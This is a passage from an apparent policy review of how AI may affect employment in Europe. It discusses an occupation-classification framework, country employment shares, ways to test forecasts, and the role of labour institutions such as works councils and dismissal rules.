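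Nurses need to be physically present and customs officers have legal responsibility, so both keep a central role. Customer service representatives face more pressure. The number of travel agents may grow, because the framework assumes that cheaper advice would bring in many more customers. For the typical occupation, a price cut of 10 per cent raises sales by about 7 per cent, which is too little to prevent job losses in Bessen's simple model.

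| Share of employment | EU | United States | Germany | Sweden | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less immediate change | 47% | 46% | 44% | 41% | 50% |
| Will reorganise | 27% | 24% | 27% | 33% | 26% |
| May grow with AI | 12% | 12% | 12% | 16% | 13% |
| Higher automation potential | 14% | 18% | 17% | 10% | 11% |

The framework includes some institutions, since licensing rules, professional liability and public budgets influence the classification, but each occupation gets the same label in every member state. The gap between Germany and Sweden therefore comes entirely from their different mixes of occupations, as Richmond says. Dismissal rules and works councils do not affect the result, and Richmond lists the effect of collective bargaining on adoption as a question for future research.

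Richmond says that the categories are not forecasts. The estimates of demand and productivity are "structured model-based priors", not measurements, and OpenAI did not check the European classification against actual use of AI in Europe. It did test one step by replacing its estimated mix of detailed occupations with the real mix from Finnish records, and no category's share changed by more than 0.85 percentage points. This supports the estimated shares, but it doesn't show that occupations were assigned to the right categories.

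Researchers could still test the framework, because it has a date and makes claims that could turn out wrong. Its demand estimates look two to three years ahead, so by 2029 employment should have fallen in occupations with higher automation potential, relative to those with less immediate change, and risen in those that may grow. Researchers could compare these forecasts with forecasts based on exposure alone, which would predict the same pressure on customer service representatives and travel agents. If exposure alone does as well, the information about licensing and demand has not improved the forecasts.

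The national totals would be a much weaker test, because an ordinary recession could easily hide the small differences between countries. If jobs with higher automation potential fell by 10 per cent, jobs that may grow rose by 5 per cent and the rest stayed the same, employment would fall by 1.1 per cent in Germany, 0.5 per cent in Finland and 0.2 per cent in Sweden.

Researchers could test whether including labour institutions improves forecasts by comparing the same occupation in different countries. If the framework consistently overstated the losses of customer service staff where works councils are strong, but not elsewhere, adding works councils would improve its forecasts.

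Such a test needs data on actual use, most of which AI companies hold. Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026), in *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs*, argue that researchers should have a right to see those data, partly because those companies also publish forecasts and policy advice. They report that participants at a June 2026 workshop in Brussels chose four indicators to track first: junior vacancies, AI exposure and adoption by occupation, changes in the structure of firms, and labour's share of national income.

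### Why AI may not follow earlier automation

Forecasts from past cases also assume that AI will affect work in roughly the same way as cash machines or robots did. One reason to doubt this is that AI may spread faster. Fan uses American data to model how workers move between occupations when demand for some occupations falls. When automation spread gradually, such moves absorbed about two-thirds of the shift in demand and recovered about half of the wage losses. If AI were to reach the same scale by 2030, moves would at first absorb less than a third of the shift and recover about a third of the losses. These figures come from a version of the model that follows workers over time, so they differ from the 20 per cent recovery given earlier.

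Fan's model does not include labour institutions, but faster change would probably make them matter more. Suppose a firm with 100 employees wants to cut 30 jobs and 10 per cent of its staff leave each year. If the change takes four years, the firm can cut the jobs by leaving vacancies unfilled, and dismissal law makes no difference to the number of jobs. If it takes one year, 20 people are still surplus, and the law affects whether the firm dismisses them, retrains them or waits. Studies of slow technologies may therefore understate the effect of institutions in a fast transition.

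AI also covers a wider range of tasks, which could weaken the same institutions. German car workers kept their jobs largely by moving to other work in the same plant. A firm that automates bookkeeping, drafting and customer emails together has fewer other jobs to offer its workers. Schaal adds that only one plant can use a robot at a time, while many firms can use the same software at once. AI may therefore spread faster than robots did.

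AI also affects different workers than robots did. When robots arrived, German works councils protected production workers but held back the gains of their colleagues in other roles. Many of those better-paid colleagues are exposed to AI, and there is no evidence yet on whether councils would protect them in the same way.

The estimates also reflect the effects of fairly weak AI systems. The Swedish and Finnish data end in 2025, and the revised American study by Dominski and Lee covers only two quarters in which AI agents were in use. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that over 70 per cent of experiments on generative AI and productivity used simple, well-defined tasks. The shortfall in the American payroll data has also kept growing, so a forecast that is accurate for 2025 may be too low for 2027.

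### Predicting how firms adjust

The best argument for using institutions in forecasts is that they help forecasters predict how firms cut jobs, and who loses, better than how many jobs go. In banking, for example, a forecaster who knew the dismissal rules in Austria and Denmark in 1987 could have guessed that Danish banks would use compulsory redundancies and that large Austrian banks would offer early retirement. But the forecaster could not have worked out from those rules how many jobs Danish banks would cut, because that depended heavily on a financial crisis.

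Researchers can score this kind of forecast too. Suppose that, of every 100 jobs lost in a country, 70 go through unfilled vacancies, 25 through early retirement and 5 through dismissal. A forecaster who considers the country's institutions predicts 60, 30 and 10, which puts 10 jobs in the wrong category. Another who assumes an American mix of 65, 0 and 35 puts 30 in the wrong category. The institutional forecast is better even if both forecasters are equally wrong about the total number of jobs lost.

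With generative AI, knowing a country's institutions has so far given forecasters little advantage even in predicting whether firms will cut jobs through dismissals or reduced hiring. The job losses in the United States and at small Danish firms that adopted the technology both came from reduced hiring. Dismissal is fairly easy in both countries, so a forecaster relying on institutions would probably have expected more dismissals. One who ignored institutions and predicted reduced hiring everywhere would have been right in both cases. Knowing the institutions should become more useful if firms want to cut jobs faster than workers leave.

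Labour law alone is also not enough to predict who loses. In Sweden, a forecaster might have expected losses among the young from the seniority rules, but could not have predicted from them that young women would lose more than young men. The average fall since ChatGPT's release was about twice as large for young women (1.6 per cent) as for young men (0.7 per cent), and the different occupations of men and women explain only a third of that gap.

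Forecasters could start a proper test now, since Norway publishes suitable data. *Tracking Early-Career Employment by Occupational Exposure in Norway*, by Hernæs and Kostøl, describes a public dashboard that compares employment growth in more and less exposed occupations every month. Between October 2022 and February 2026, employment grew by 0.1 per cent in the most exposed occupations and by 0.3 per cent in the least exposed. Similar dashboards in other countries, with separate counts of people hired, dismissed and retired, would let researchers score forecasts of how firms adjust as well as forecasts of total employment.
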